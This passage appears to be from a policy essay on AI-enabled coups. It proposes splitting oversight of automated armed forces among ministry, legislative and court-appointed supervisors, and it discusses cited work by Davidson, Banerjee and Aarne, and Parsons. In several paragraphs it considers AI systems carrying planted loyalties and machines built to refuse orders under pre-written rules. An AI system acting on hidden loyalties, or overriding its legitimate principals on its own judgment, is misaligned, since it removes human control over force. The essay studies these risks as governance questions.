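The main objection to copying any of these systems is that they protect rulers from their armies without protecting citizens from the rulers. In January 2026 Iran's forces obeyed orders and killed thousands of protesters, as their supervisors wanted. If a government built the same controls into automated forces, both the machines and the officials supervising them would be obedient, which would suit a president who meant to stay in office illegally.

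Critics of the AI-coup literature have pointed out that a leader who believed its warnings might put allies in charge of the AI companies, and fear of a coup could serve as the excuse. Many official remedies also assume that the government is the potential victim. Banerjee and Aarne would have intelligence agencies test developers' security and the Department of Homeland Security set up a centre for sharing threat information. These measures make sense against foreign spies but give little protection if the person planting the loyalty in an AI system runs the government.

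A democracy could use some of the same devices for a different purpose by changing whom the supervisors answer to. If the defence ministry appointed one supervisor, the legislature another and the courts a third, a ruler could no longer replace all three by decree. Suppose this cut the chance of a shared failure from 5 to 1 per cent. The chance that all three missed a plot would then fall from 5.1 to 1.1 per cent. The ministry's supervisor would have reason to watch for mutiny, while the other two would have reason to report illegal orders from the top, which no political officer in the four armies had any reason to do.

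The machines' instructions would have to change too. *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too* (Parsons, 2025) argues that the American military's duty to obey civilian leaders is not absolute, and that political neutrality requires disobedience in some extraordinary circumstances. An officer can judge those circumstances when they arise, but a machine needs a rule that someone has written beforehand, and that person's politics will matter a great deal.

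Davidson and his co-authors favour systems that follow the law rather than a leader. AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) also discusses the drawbacks of this idea. A ruler with a compliant legislature can change the law, and the law is often unclear in an emergency, when a machine that refuses a legitimate order could cost lives.

Courts and legislatures are slow, and a hostile faction that could switch off the army might do so during a war. One answer is to let commanders respond to a foreign attack on their own authority but require outside consent before automated forces act against people at home. Rulers would then be tempted to describe protesters as foreign agents, so they should not decide alone which rule applies.

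Supervisors chosen by other institutions are only as independent as those institutions. Iran's Assembly of Experts is supposed to oversee the Supreme Leader, but Guards veterans reportedly threatened its members. Taiwan is more encouraging. Its political officers now serve the state instead of a party, a change that came after martial law ended, when the party was already losing its monopoly on power. This suggests that courts and legislatures need to be independent of the ruler before they take charge of the supervisors, because the supervisors are unlikely to bring about that independence.
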